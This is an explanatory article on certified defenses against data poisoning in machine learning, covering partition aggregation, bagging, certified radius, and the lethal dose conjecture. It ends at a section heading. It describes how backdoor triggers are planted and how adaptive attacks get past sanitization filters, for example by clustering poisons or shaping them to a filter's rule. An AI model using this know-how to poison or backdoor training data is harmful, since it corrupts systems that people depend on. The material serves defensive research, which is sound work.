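# How certified defenses against data poisoning fail when the attack falls outside their assumptions

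## What does a certificate against data poisoning promise?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts a machine learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. A poison is a training example that the attacker has inserted or altered. The attack is possible because developers often train on examples from people they do not know. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual methods. An outsider can put corrupted files on the web for a data-gathering bot to collect, or send bad examples directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter.

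The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. It considers such attacks difficult to mount outside the laboratory but lists real cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In both cases, the attackers relied on the system continuing to learn from new data after its release.

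### Goals and threat models

Attackers usually want one of three things. The crudest is to lower the model's overall accuracy. Early attackers did this to spam filters by sending spam full of words from ordinary mail, so that the filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. This kind of attack tends to show up in routine monitoring because accuracy falls.

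A targeted attack changes the model's predictions on a few chosen inputs and leaves its other predictions unchanged. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who wants a "fake news" classifier to accept every page from one website.

The remaining goal is to plant a backdoor, a behavior that the attacker installs during training and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published version, BadNets (2017), the attacker put a small patch on some training images and relabeled them as a class of the attacker's choice. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A backdoor attacker has to act on both the training data and the input at the time of use.

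Whether a defense can stop data poisoning depends on what the attacker is able to do. A threat model states what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. Researchers use quite different threat models. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) uses two. In the bounded model, the attacker picks up to n training examples and may change each feature of an example by at most a small amount ε, with a separate limit on label changes. In the unbounded model, the attacker replaces up to n examples with arbitrary ones. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) lets the attacker add examples but not change existing ones, because adding data may require only a user account, while altering stored data requires breaking into the system.

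These papers assume a well-informed attacker. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang assume that the attacker knows both the defense and the clean training data, because relying on secrecy is poor security practice and a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway. A guarantee that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one with the same power over the data.

Developers updated *Tay* and the Gmail filter repeatedly on new feedback, so an attacker could adapt along the way. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) considers this situation, which a threat model with a single, finished training set does not automatically describe.

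### Why surviving known attacks is weak evidence

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang point out that a defense can withstand every known attack and still fail against a new one, because the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless.

Koh and his co-authors showed that a defense can stop existing attacks and still fail badly against attacks designed for it. They studied sanitization, which means removing suspicious training examples before training, using five filters that spot outliers in different ways. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters. They then designed three attacks with the filters in mind. With poison amounting to 3% of the clean data, the error rose from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier and from 12% to 29% for a film review classifier.

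One filter discards any training example that lies far from its nearest neighbors. The attacker defeats it by placing the poisons close together, so that each poison's nearest neighbors are other poisons. For filters that a small cluster does not fool, the attacker uses the filter's rule as a constraint when searching for poisons, so the search considers only examples the filter will keep.

This attacker knew the whole training procedure and even the test set, but *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) suggests that an attack can succeed with less knowledge, at least against models that predict a number. The attacker there knows the training data and the model but not the defense, and favors poisons that are hard to detect. The attack got past existing defenses, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one.

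Testing practice has not caught up either. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, read 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025 and found that researchers almost never tested a defense against an attacker who knew about it. Over 73% of the defenses had results on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small and rather easy image collections. When the team reran selected defenses on harder data and against stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, observe that evaluators of targeted attacks usually report the average success over randomly chosen targets, which hides the inputs that are much easier to poison than others.

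### What a proof adds

The difference between testing and proof is easiest to see in symbols. Let D be the clean training set, M the training procedure, and J the damage to the trained model, for instance its number of test errors. The threat model determines a set A(D), which contains every dataset that the attacker could produce from D. The defender would like to know the worst case:

max J(M(D′)) over all D′ in A(D).

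Each attack that a tester runs produces one poisoned dataset D′, and the damage from it is a lower bound on the maximum damage that any attack within the threat model can cause. Running more attacks may raise this lower bound but cannot show that no worse attack exists. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can cause a stated failure. The proof usually gives an upper bound on the maximum damage. If that bound is below the level that counts as failure, then no attack the tester missed can cause the failure, provided it is within the threat model.

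An upper bound can be loose, though. Sosnin and his co-authors distinguish a sound method, which never issues a false guarantee, from a complete one, which always finds the guarantee when it is true. Most methods for ordinary neural network training are sound but not complete. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), for example, tracks a range of values that contains every model the attacker could cause, but the range may also include models that no real attack can produce. If such a method gives no certificate, the prediction may be fragile, or the bound may just be too loose.

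Sosnin and colleagues get both properties by encoding the poisoning, every training step and the final evaluation in one optimization problem and solving it exactly. This takes a lot of computation, and they demonstrate it on small, linear models. Goldblum and colleagues judged in 2020 that certified defenses were still far from meaningful guarantees at realistic scale. The exact method does not change that, although looser methods that need less computation work on larger models.

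### Two kinds of guarantee

Certificates differ in what they count as a failure, and two types dominate the literature.

A pointwise certificate concerns the prediction on one particular input. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, provide the standard example. They train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote, and the margin of the vote yields the proof. Their attacker may insert or delete any examples at all, and they measure the attack by the symmetric difference, the number of examples that are in one of two datasets but not in both. Let f(D, x) be the prediction for input x after training on D. The guarantee has this form:

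if the symmetric difference between D and D′ is at most r, then f(D′, x) = f(D, x).

The other type of certificate bounds the model's average error, or a related penalty, over the data it is likely to meet. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang derive such a bound for defenders who filter out outliers and then train on the rest. Their bound is approximate. It requires that the training set be large enough for performance on it to resemble performance on new data, and that removing outliers from the clean data have little effect on the model.

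A bound on average error is the natural defense against an attacker who wants to ruin the model in general, while a pointwise certificate is the natural defense against a targeted attack. Suppose that a malware detector has a proven error bound of 7% and scans 1,000 typical files. The bound allows about 70 mistakes and does not restrict which files they fall on, so an attacker who wants to get a single program past the detector can succeed without violating the bound. A pointwise certificate for that program would rule this out, but it would not cover any other file.

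**A certified prediction may still be wrong.** The theorem guarantees only that a limited amount of poisoning won't change the prediction, not that the prediction is correct. In one configuration, with 50 voting models and no attacker, Levine and Feizi's classifier labeled 70.16% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If the models agree strongly enough on a wrong label for one of the other images, the theorem still certifies that label.

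The defender can apply the theorem without the clean dataset, because D can be the data that arrived, even if it has already been poisoned. The defender computes r from that data, and if the attacker made no more than r changes, the clean data would have produced the same prediction. However, the defender does not know how many changes the attacker made.

### Certified radius and certified accuracy

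The certified radius of a prediction, r in the guarantee above, is the largest number of training-set changes under which the prediction is proved to stay the same. A radius of 0 means the proof does not cover even one change.

To describe a whole model, researchers fix a budget, meaning a number of changes that they allow the attacker, and report certified accuracy: the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius at least as large as the budget. Take five test inputs with radii 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14, and suppose that the model classifies all five correctly. At a budget of 5, the inputs with radii 5, 9 and 14 qualify. Three out of five gives a certified accuracy of 60%. Other budgets give other figures:

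| Attacker's budget (changes) | Inputs that qualify | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 1–2 | 4 | 80% |
| 3–5 | 3 | 60% |
| 6–9 | 2 | 40% |
| 10–14 | 1 | 20% |
| 15 or more | 0 | 0% |

Certified accuracy depends on correctness as much as on the radius. If the model had misclassified the input with radius 9, certified accuracy at a budget of 5 would be 40%, even though that prediction would be just as stable.

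The 60% is a lower bound, since at least three of the five predictions remain correct whatever an attacker does with five changes. The inputs with radii 0 and 2 might also stay correct, because the proof doesn't show that five changes can alter their predictions. Levine and Feizi also let the attacker choose a different set of five changes for each test input. Two inputs could each be vulnerable to some set of five changes without any single set breaking both.

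Levine and Feizi's method certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine insertions or deletions in a training set of 50,000. On MNIST, a far easier dataset of handwritten digits, it certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 such changes in a training set of 60,000.

### Where that leaves the attacker

For the input with radius 9, if the proof is correct and the code implements it faithfully, an attacker who makes five changes cannot alter the prediction, however clever the poisons are. Stronger attacks of the same type may expose a bug, but they cannot test the defense itself. A useful test of a certified defense has to look for a threat-model mismatch, which is a difference between the attacker the certificate assumes and the attacker a deployed system faces. Sosnin and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker influences only the training data,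 and that the model's starting values and the order of the examples are fixed. NIST, however, lists control of the source code as well as the training data among the capabilities of real attackers.

A certificate's guarantee can depend on five assumptions. The certificate counts changes in some unit, such as one example, and an attacker may be able to make many such changes easily. Voting proofs require that a poison in one part of the data affects only the model trained on that part. Some components, such as an outlier filter or a pretrained model, may have to be clean for the guarantee to hold. The certificate covers particular inputs, and the attacker may present others. Finally, whoever trains the model must do so honestly, with the code, data order and settings that the proof describes.

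## How do voting defenses prove their guarantees?

A voting defense limits how many votes an attacker can affect. In partition aggregation, the voting models, called base models, learn from disjoint parts of the training data, so each poisoned example can influence only one base model and therefore one vote. If the leading label is far enough ahead, an attacker who can make only a few changes cannot overturn it. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes schemes of this kind as the state of the art for certifying image classifiers against poisoning.

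### The algorithm

Deep Partition Aggregation, the method of Levine and Feizi, is the simplest version. The defender chooses the number of partitions, k, and then follows these steps:

1. Hash each example. A hash function turns an example into a whole number. For images, the original version just adds up the pixel values.
2. Form k partitions. Divide the number by k and use the remainder as the partition's number. With k = 50, an image whose pixel values add up to 312,417 goes to partition 17.
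3. Sort each partition by pixel values and labels, so that the order in which the examples arrived has no effect.
4. Fix the random seed, the number from which the training software generates its random choices.
5. Train one base model on each partition.
6. Vote. Each base model predicts a label for the input, and the label with the most votes wins. In a tie, the label that comes earlier in a fixed list wins.

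The proof depends on sorting the training examples and fixing the random seed. Neural network training starts from random weights and processes the examples in some order, so without these steps, two runs on identical data usually produce slightly different models. A base model could then change its vote even though the attacker never touched its partition.

Levine and Feizi use each partition's number as the random seed for training its model. The proof would also hold with a single seed for all the models, but different seeds make the models' mistakes less alike, which usually makes the vote slightly more accurate. On CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions, accuracy was 55.65% with different seeds and 55.24% with a shared one.

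### The theorem and its proof

For a given input, let c be the winning label and n_c the number of votes for it. Let c′ stand for any other label. The certified radius is

r = ⌊ (n_c − max (n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2 ⌋

where the maximum runs over all the other labels, and the half brackets mean rounding down. The tie-breaking term t_c′ is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c, and 0 if c would win it. The theorem guarantees that every training set whose symmetric difference from the original is at most r gives the same prediction, c.

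If two training sets differ by r examples, at most r of their partitions differ, because the hash function assigns each example to one partition regardless of what else the dataset contains. Every other partition contains the same examples, sorted into the same order, and the training run uses the same seed. Training on it therefore produces the same base model, which casts the same vote, so at most r votes can change.

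A changed vote shrinks the gap between the winner and a rival by at most two, which happens when the vote moves from the winner to that rival. So r changed votes shrink the gap by at most 2r. The winner stays the same if the remaining gap is at least 0 against each rival that loses ties and at least 1 against each rival that wins them. The formula gives the largest r that meets this requirement for every rival.

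This argument holds whatever the poisons look like, because it assumes that the attacker controls the vote of every base model whose partition they alter. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch et al., 2026) identifies this as the key worst-case assumption behind such certificates. For attacks on labels, the proof assumes that a single flipped label can change a base model's prediction. This makes the proof simple and general, but the certified radius may be much smaller than the number of changes a real attacker would need.

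### An example with 50 models

Suppose 50 base models classify a picture. Thirty vote for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 for "fox", and "cat" wins ties. The radius is (30 − 12) / 2 = 9.

The most efficient attack on "cat" places each poison in a different partition whose model voted for "cat" and switches that model's vote to "dog". Nine such changes bring the vote to 21–21, and "cat" wins the tie. The tenth makes it 20–22, so "dog" wins. If "dog" won ties, the ninth change would be enough, and the radius would be 8.

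Any other attack needs more changes. A poison that changes a model's vote from "fox" to "dog" narrows the gap by one vote instead of two, and a poison in a partition whose model already votes for "dog" doesn't narrow it. Making "fox" win would take at least 12 changes.

The tenth change can flip the prediction, but only if all ten poisons land in separate partitions and each one changes the vote of a model that also learned from hundreds of clean examples.

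### When the data may already be poisoned

The theorem still applies when the defender has only poisoned data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) states it for any two training sets, clean or not, and their symmetric difference is the same whichever set comes first.

Say the 30–12–8 vote came from such data. If the attacker made at most nine changes, the clean data would also have given "cat".

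The clean vote could have been quite different, however, such as 21–21–8, which the attacker then turned into 30–12–8 by changing nine votes. The prediction is "cat" in both cases, but the radius on the clean data would have been 0, because the theorem guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not the margin.

With ten changes, the attacker could have turned a clean vote of 20–22–8, in which "dog" was ahead, into the same 30–12–8 vote for "cat". The defender would again compute a radius of 9. An attacker who exceeds the budget can create a large margin for the wrong label, so a large radius is not evidence that the data is clean.

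### The original results

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In the table below, the median radius is the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%. The number of examples per partition is the size of the training set divided by k.

| Dataset | Partitions (k) | Examples per partition | Average accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote without an attack | Median radius |
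|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The last CIFAR-10 row has no median radius because the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images even without an attack.

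The median of 509 on MNIST is about 0.85% of the training set, while nine changes on CIFAR-10 are only 0.018%. The difference comes from how much data each task requires. A model can learn something useful about handwritten digits from 20 images, but CIFAR-10 models need far more examples to become accurate. At k = 3,000, the average MNIST base model is wrong about half the time, but the wrong votes are spread over nine other digits, so the vote as a whole is right 93% of the time.

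With k base models, the certified radius cannot exceed k/2 even if all the models agree, so 50 models can never certify more than 25 changes. Using more partitions raises this limit but leaves each model with less data, which makes the vote less accurate.

The median radius does not fully show this trade-off. Wang and colleagues report certified accuracy for the same method on CIFAR-10 at several budgets. With a budget of 10 changes, 50 partitions certify 46.44% of the test images and 250 certify 44.31%. With a budget of 20, 250 partitions certify more images than 50 do, 34.01% compared with 19.36%. A defender who expects a larger attack would choose more partitions and accept lower accuracy in ordinary use.

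Training many models takes relatively little computation because each one learns from so little data. On a single graphics processor, the 50 CIFAR-10 models took about a minute and a half each to train, or roughly 75 minutes in total. The training can also be split across several processors.

### What the hash function must do

The proof requires the hash function to assign each example to a partition based only on that example. If a defender instead gave the first 1,000 images in a file to the first model, the next 1,000 to the second, and so on, an attacker who inserted one image at the top of the file would push one image across every boundary. All 50 partitions would change, so a single insertion could alter all 50 votes.

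Gosch and colleagues state the requirement more generally, for data whose items are related to one another. An item's partition must not depend on any other item that the attacker may have changed, but it may depend on data that the defender knows to be clean. They apply this to graphs, assuming that the attacker can add or remove links and change the labels of nodes but cannot change the nodes' other features. They can therefore assign each link to a partition by hashing the features of the two nodes it joins. If the scheme copies an item into several partitions, the defender has to count every partition that the item can affect, so the proof covers fewer changes.

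It also helps if the hash function produces partitions of roughly equal size, because models trained on very few examples are less accurate. Partition balance affects the size of the certified radius but not the validity of the proof.

The hash function does not have to be secret, because the radius already allows for an attacker who places every poison in the best possible partition. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) reports informally that the use of pixel sums confused researchers, some of whom wrongly assumed that attackers could easily aim their poisons at a particular base model. With a plain sum, raising one pixel by one step does move an image to the next partition, but aiming poisons this way cannot defeat the certificate.

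They still replaced the pixel sum. Their version multiplies each pixel value by a random weight, adds the results and keeps the remainder after division by the first prime number above 2^48. Two different images get the same value with probability at most one divided by that prime. The researchers use two independent sets of weights, which give each image two values. Across the 1,281,167 training images in their reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the probability that at least one pair of images shares both values is about 10^−17.

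This makes it harder for an attacker to steer an image into a chosen partition. It also speeds up sorting, since the defender can compare hash values instead of comparing images pixel by pixel.

### Bagging

Bagging means training many models on random subsamples of the data and taking a vote. Statisticians developed it to improve accuracy. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that it also protects against poisoning.

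Each model trains on m examples that the defender draws at random, with replacement, from the n training examples. Unlike in partition aggregation, one poisoned example can end up in the subsamples of many models. If m is much smaller than n, however, most subsamples will not contain it.

The proof uses vote shares instead of vote counts. The vote share of a label is the probability that a model trained on a random subsample predicts it. Suppose the attacker replaces r of the n examples. A random subsample misses all the replaced examples with probability (1 − r/n)^m, so the share of subsamples that contain at least one is

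q = 1 − (1 − r/n)^m.

In the worst case, every model with a contaminated subsample switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up. If q is the share of such models, the gap between the two vote shares shrinks by 2q, so the prediction is safe as long as the original gap is larger than 2q.

With a training set of 50,000 examples and subsamples of 1,000, each model gets the same amount of data as with 50 partitions of CIFAR-10. If the leading label has 60% of the votes and the runner-up 24%, the same proportions as 30 and 12 votes out of 50, the gap is 36 percentage points. Replacing nine examples contaminates about 16.5% of the subsamples, and twice that is 33%, which is less than the gap. Replacing ten contaminates 18.1%, and twice that is slightly more than 36%, so the radius is again 9.

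The two nines measure slightly different things. Jia and colleagues count a replaced example as one change, whereas the symmetric difference counts it as two, a deletion and an insertion. Their formulas give larger radii for weaker attackers, in this example 15 for one who can only insert examples and 22 for one who can only delete them.

### Estimated shares and failure probability

The defender cannot calculate the vote shares exactly because there are too many possible subsamples. The defender instead trains many models (1,000 in most of Jia and colleagues' experiments) and estimates the shares from their votes. A standard statistical method gives a lower bound on the leading label's share and an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and the defender computes the radius from these bounds.

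Bounds estimated from a random sample have a small probability of being wrong. The failure probability, α, is the highest chance the defender will accept that at least one certificate in a batch is false. In the experiments, α was 0.001 for a batch of 10,000 test images. The researchers divided α among the images, so the bounds for each image have at most a one in ten million chance of failing.

Such strict bounds reduce the radius. If 600 of 1,000 models vote for the leading label and 240 for the runner-up, the estimated shares are 60% and 24%, as before. But the gap between the bounds is only about 19 percentage points rather than 36, which cuts the radius roughly in half. Training more models would bring the bounds closer to the estimated shares.

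If the lower bound for the leading label does not exceed the upper bound for the runner-up, the procedure abstains, returning neither a label nor a radius, because the sample does not establish which label has the larger vote share. This tends to happen when the vote is close.

On MNIST, with subsamples of 100 images, bagging had a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 poisoned examples. Earlier methods were much weaker because they trained every model on the entire training set, including every poisoned example. On an easier version of the task with only the digits 1 and 7, bagging certified 96.95% of the test images against 50 poisoned examples, while the earlier methods certified none.

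Bagging's one practical advantage over partition aggregation is that its proof allows random training, so the defender does not have to sort the data or fix a seed. Its main disadvantage is that its certificates may be false, whereas partition aggregation gives exact certificates however many inputs the system handles. As Wang and colleagues point out, bagging's limit on errors covers a fixed number of inputs, while an online service may handle new inputs indefinitely. The chance of at least one false certificate therefore grows over time unless the defender keeps tightening the bounds.

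Partition aggregation also did better in the researchers' comparison on CIFAR-10. It certified more than 46% of the test images against 10 poisons and about 34% against 20, while methods based on random subsamples certified less than 40% and less than 25%. The comparison is fair if the attacker only inserts examples, which they consider the most practical threat, but it somewhat disadvantages bagging if the attacker replaces examples.

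### Tighter certificates

Several later methods still use voting but use more of the information in the votes. In Finite Aggregation, Wang and colleagues split the data into smaller pieces and give each piece to several base models. They then use the votes of the models that share a piece to work out how much damage poison in that piece could do. This raised the share of CIFAR-10 test images with certified correct predictions by up to 3.87 percentage points, but the defender has to train several times as many models.

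*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which each base model votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scores higher. In the 30–12–8 example, the eight models that voted "fox" would now vote for "cat" or "dog". This often widens the margin, and combined with Finite Aggregation it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 4.73 points.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop the assumption that one change to a partition is enough to change its model's prediction. For attackers who can only change labels, they calculate how many labels in each partition must be flipped to make its model predict each other label. They then find the fewest total flips that would change the result of the vote. On CIFAR-10, 10 partitions certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more label flips in the median than 1,000 partitions under the usual assumption. That result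 is for idealized neural networks with infinitely wide layers.

### The exact conditions

For partition aggregation, a radius of r for an input x is valid under these conditions:

- The attacker inserts and deletes at most r training examples in total.
- The partition of each example depends only on that example, or on other data that the attacker cannot change.
- Each base model learns from its own partition and from nothing else that the attacker can influence.
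- Training and prediction are deterministic. The same set of examples always gives a base model that predicts the same label for x.
- The input is x itself. Wang and Feizi extend the guarantee to inputs with a backdoor trigger, but only by assuming that the trigger would fail against a model trained without poisons.
- The defender counts the votes correctly and uses a fixed rule for ties.

Bagging keeps the budget and the requirement that the input be x itself, but counts a replaced example as one change. Instead of the conditions on partitions and determinism, it requires the defender to draw every subsample uniformly and independently from the training set, in a way the attacker cannot influence. The attacker may affect a base model only through the examples in its subsample. Even when these conditions hold, the certificates hold only up to the failure probability, and only for the number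 of inputs that the defender allowed for when setting the bounds.

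## How much robustness is there beyond the certified number?

A certified radius, as Levine and Feizi define it, is only a lower bound on the tampering needed to change a prediction. In practice, partition aggregation sometimes withstands attacks hundreds of times larger than its radius. Whether a defender can rely on that extra robustness depends on why the attacks fail.

Actual robustness can exceed the certified radius because the voting proof assumes that a single poison is enough to control a base model's vote. In the earlier vote of 30 for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 for "fox", the radius was 9 because an attacker who controlled ten models could make "dog" win. If the attacker needs five poisons to control each model, the smallest successful attack takes 50 poisons, but the radius is still 9 because the formula uses only the vote counts.

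The defender cannot multiply the certified radius by five, though, because that factor would come only from the poisons people have tried. A better poison might need only one or two times the radius.

### Attacking far above the radius

Wang and Feizi measured what happens above the radius on their reduced version of ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes. They trained one ResNet-50 (a common image classifier) at twice its usual width on all the data and compared it with votes of 3, 4, 7, 9 and 16 base models. They made the base models narrower as their number grew, to limit the total computation.

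In their backdoor attack, they picked training images at random, put a black square in the middle of each, and relabeled them all as one target class. After training, they put the same square on every test image and counted how many the model assigned to the target class. The square was 16 by 16 pixels, a sixteenth of the image, in one version and a single pixel in the other.

With 16 partitions, the certificate covers at most 8 changes, even when all 16 models agree on an input. Altering an existing image counts as two changes in the symmetric difference, so the smallest attack in the study, with 32 poisoned images, made 64 changes, eight times this limit. The largest had 3,843 poisoned images, or 0.3% of the training set. The table gives the attack's success rate for some of the defenses.

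| Trigger | Poisoned images | Single model | 3 partitions | 7 partitions | 16 partitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 patch | 32 | 70.27% | 54.20% | 47.36% | 22.51% |
| 16×16 patch | 64 | 85.22% | 82.23% | 75.21% | 56.71% |
| 16×16 patch | 128 | 95.04% | 90.78% | 89.70% | 83.50% |
| 16×16 patch | 384 | 98.27% | 97.56% | 97.34% | 97.25% |
| 1×1 patch | 384 | 0.52% | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| 1×1 patch | 1,281 | 67.36% | 15.45% | 1.91% | 0.35% |
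| 1×1 patch | 3,843 | 80.89% | 75.04% | 29.08% | 2.13% |

Using 16 partitions cut the attack's success rate by more than two thirds when 32 poisoned images carried the large patch. The advantage shrank quickly as the number of poisoned images grew, and at 384 the vote gave almost no benefit. The single-pixel trigger was much weaker and needed more than 384 poisoned images to work even against the undefended model. At 1,281 images, 16 partitions reduced its success rate to 0.35%. About 0.1% of the test images belong to the target class anyway, so the attack had practically failed.

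Surviving an attack above the certified radius is evidence only about the attacks tried. The 16 models resisted 1,281 poisoned images with the single-pixel trigger, but the larger patch, with the same number of images, succeeded on 99.00% of the test set. A tester who had tried only the single-pixel trigger might have concluded that the defense's real limit was in the thousands.

### Poisoning overfitting

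It isn't obvious why voting should help above the certified radius. If poisoned examples are spread randomly across the partitions, each partition contains about the same percentage of them as the full training set. If the base models learned the trigger as readily as the single large model, they would choose the target class just as often, and voting would be no safer.

Wang and Feizi argue that the absolute number of poisons matters as well as the percentage. They define poisoning overfitting as a fall in attack success when the training set gets smaller and the percentage of poison stays the same. With 1,281 poisoned images and 16 partitions, each base model is trained on about 80 poisoned images among roughly 80,000. The percentage is still 0.1%, but the model can fit those 80 or so images individually without learning a general rule about the trigger pixel, so the trigger has little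 effect on images outside its training set.

The proof assumes that one poison is enough to capture a model, but the number needed can range from a handful to more than 200, depending on the trigger. With 128 poisoned images carrying the large patch, each of the 16 models was trained on about eight of them, and the attack succeeded on 83.50% of test images. With 3,843 carrying the single pixel, each model was trained on about 240, and the attack succeeded on 2.13%.

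Wang and Feizi treat poisoning overfitting as a joint assumption about the learner and the attack, and suggest that attackers could design poisons to avoid it. If a model could learn the trigger from two or three poisoned examples, voting would lose most of its benefit against attacks larger than the certified radius.

Their own attacks made no such attempt. They argue that a crude patch is a strong test for this kind of defense, because a visible square and a wrong label are drawbacks only if the defender filters the data, and a plain vote does not. That is a fair point about how the poisons look, but the researchers placed them at random and did not optimize the trigger against the ensemble. An attacker who knew the hash function could choose images that all fall into half of the partitions, which would double the number in each of those.

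### The cost in accuracy

The extra partitions also made the classifier much less accurate when there was no attack, as the table shows. The last column gives the accuracy of a single model trained on one partition of the data.

| Partitions | Most changes a certificate could cover | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defense) | 0 | 52.53% | 52.53% |
| 3 | 1 | 35.92% | 32.88% |
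| 4 | 2 | 32.06% | 24.02% |
| 7 | 3 | 25.96% | 18.56% |
| 9 | 4 | 23.57% | 15.40% |
| 16 | 8 | 18.29% | 10.93% |

A defender who uses 16 partitions loses almost two thirds of the original accuracy and gets a certificate of at most 8 changes in a training set of more than a million images. Most inputs probably get a smaller certificate, because certifying 8 changes requires a unanimous vote, and models that are right about 11% of the time probably rarely all agree.

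The loss of accuracy is smaller on easier tasks. If the classifier may name 100 candidate classes instead of one, accuracy falls only from 97.03% for the single model to 92.70% with 3 partitions and 83.17% with 16. Training all 16 narrow models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model, but classifying the 50,000 test images in batches of 128 took 119.4 seconds instead of 14.8.

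Voting improved on the individual base models by only 3 to 8 percentage points, so the base models had to be decent themselves. This differs from the MNIST results, which showed that weak but varied models can be accurate together. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the largest number of partitions that preserves accuracy is the size of the training set divided by the number of examples a single model needs to reach the desired accuracy. A defender can estimate the number of examples needed with little compute by training one model on a small share of the data.

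### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi, in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), propose that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to make an accurate prediction, then no defense can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N.

The formal version concerns one input x with correct label y. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts y with at least a fixed probability τ. For any learner trained on N examples, some attack lowers the probability of predicting y to that of a random guess or below, with an expected number of insertions and removals proportional to N/n. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data.

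Intuitively, a random sample of n examples from a training set of N examples that contains N/n poisons will include one poison on average. A learner that needs at least n examples to learn the task therefore cannot expect a random sample of that size to be clean.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simplified problems. In the easiest, the defender already knows which inputs belong together and has to learn only the names of the groups. Say there are 1,000 photos in ten groups of 100. The defender needs on the order of ten labeled photos, one per group. An attacker who swaps the "cat" and "dog" labels changes the labels of 200 photos, and the result is identical to the dataset that would exist if the two names were reversed. No method that learns the names from the data can detect the swap. With more groups, the defender needs more clean examples, and the share of the data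 the attacker has to change shrinks in inverse proportion.

One of the other two proofs covers a problem in which the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner has to memorize them. The other covers a problem in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud around an unknown center.

They also give a more general argument for the conjecture. Suppose the training data could come from either of two slightly different distributions, and the right answer for x depends on which one it is. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to the same event. Telling the distributions apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing, on average, δN of the N examples. If 1/δ examples are also enough to tell the distributions apart,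 then n is about 1/δ and the attacker needs about N/n changes, as the conjecture predicts. But the argument gives only a minimum for n, so it does not prove the conjecture.

#### How much improvement is possible

If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defense. Giving each partition n examples produces N/n base models, and when each model favors the right label by a margin of τ, the vote certifies about τN/(2n) changes. A better way of combining votes could therefore improve only the constant. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 1,000 per model, N/n is 50, while 50 partitions can certify at most 25 changes and the median was 9. These figures only indicate the scale, because the conjecture does not give the constant and the best possible learner may need far fewer than 1,000 images.

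The larger gains would have to come from models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only the data augmentation, the random alterations that developers apply to training images. With stronger alterations, base models reached the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. The researchers could therefore use more partitions at the same accuracy, which roughly doubled the number of changes that the vote could certify on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on GTSRB.

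They also looked at an apparent counterexample. On CIFAR-10, classifiers that label an image by its nearest neighbors in the training set had certified robustness to much larger attacks than partition aggregation had, if the defender accepted low accuracy. The nearest-neighbor method measures similarity with hand-designed image features, which help it learn from few examples. When partition aggregation's base model was a nearest-neighbor classifier using the same features, the two methods were about equally robust.

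Under the conjecture, the amount of poisoning any defense can survive against the best attack has a limit on the same scale as the voting certificate. This makes the ImageNet result, in which 16 models survived thousands of single-pixel poisons, look more like a sign of a weak attack than of robustness beyond the certificate.

### Counting label flips inside each partition

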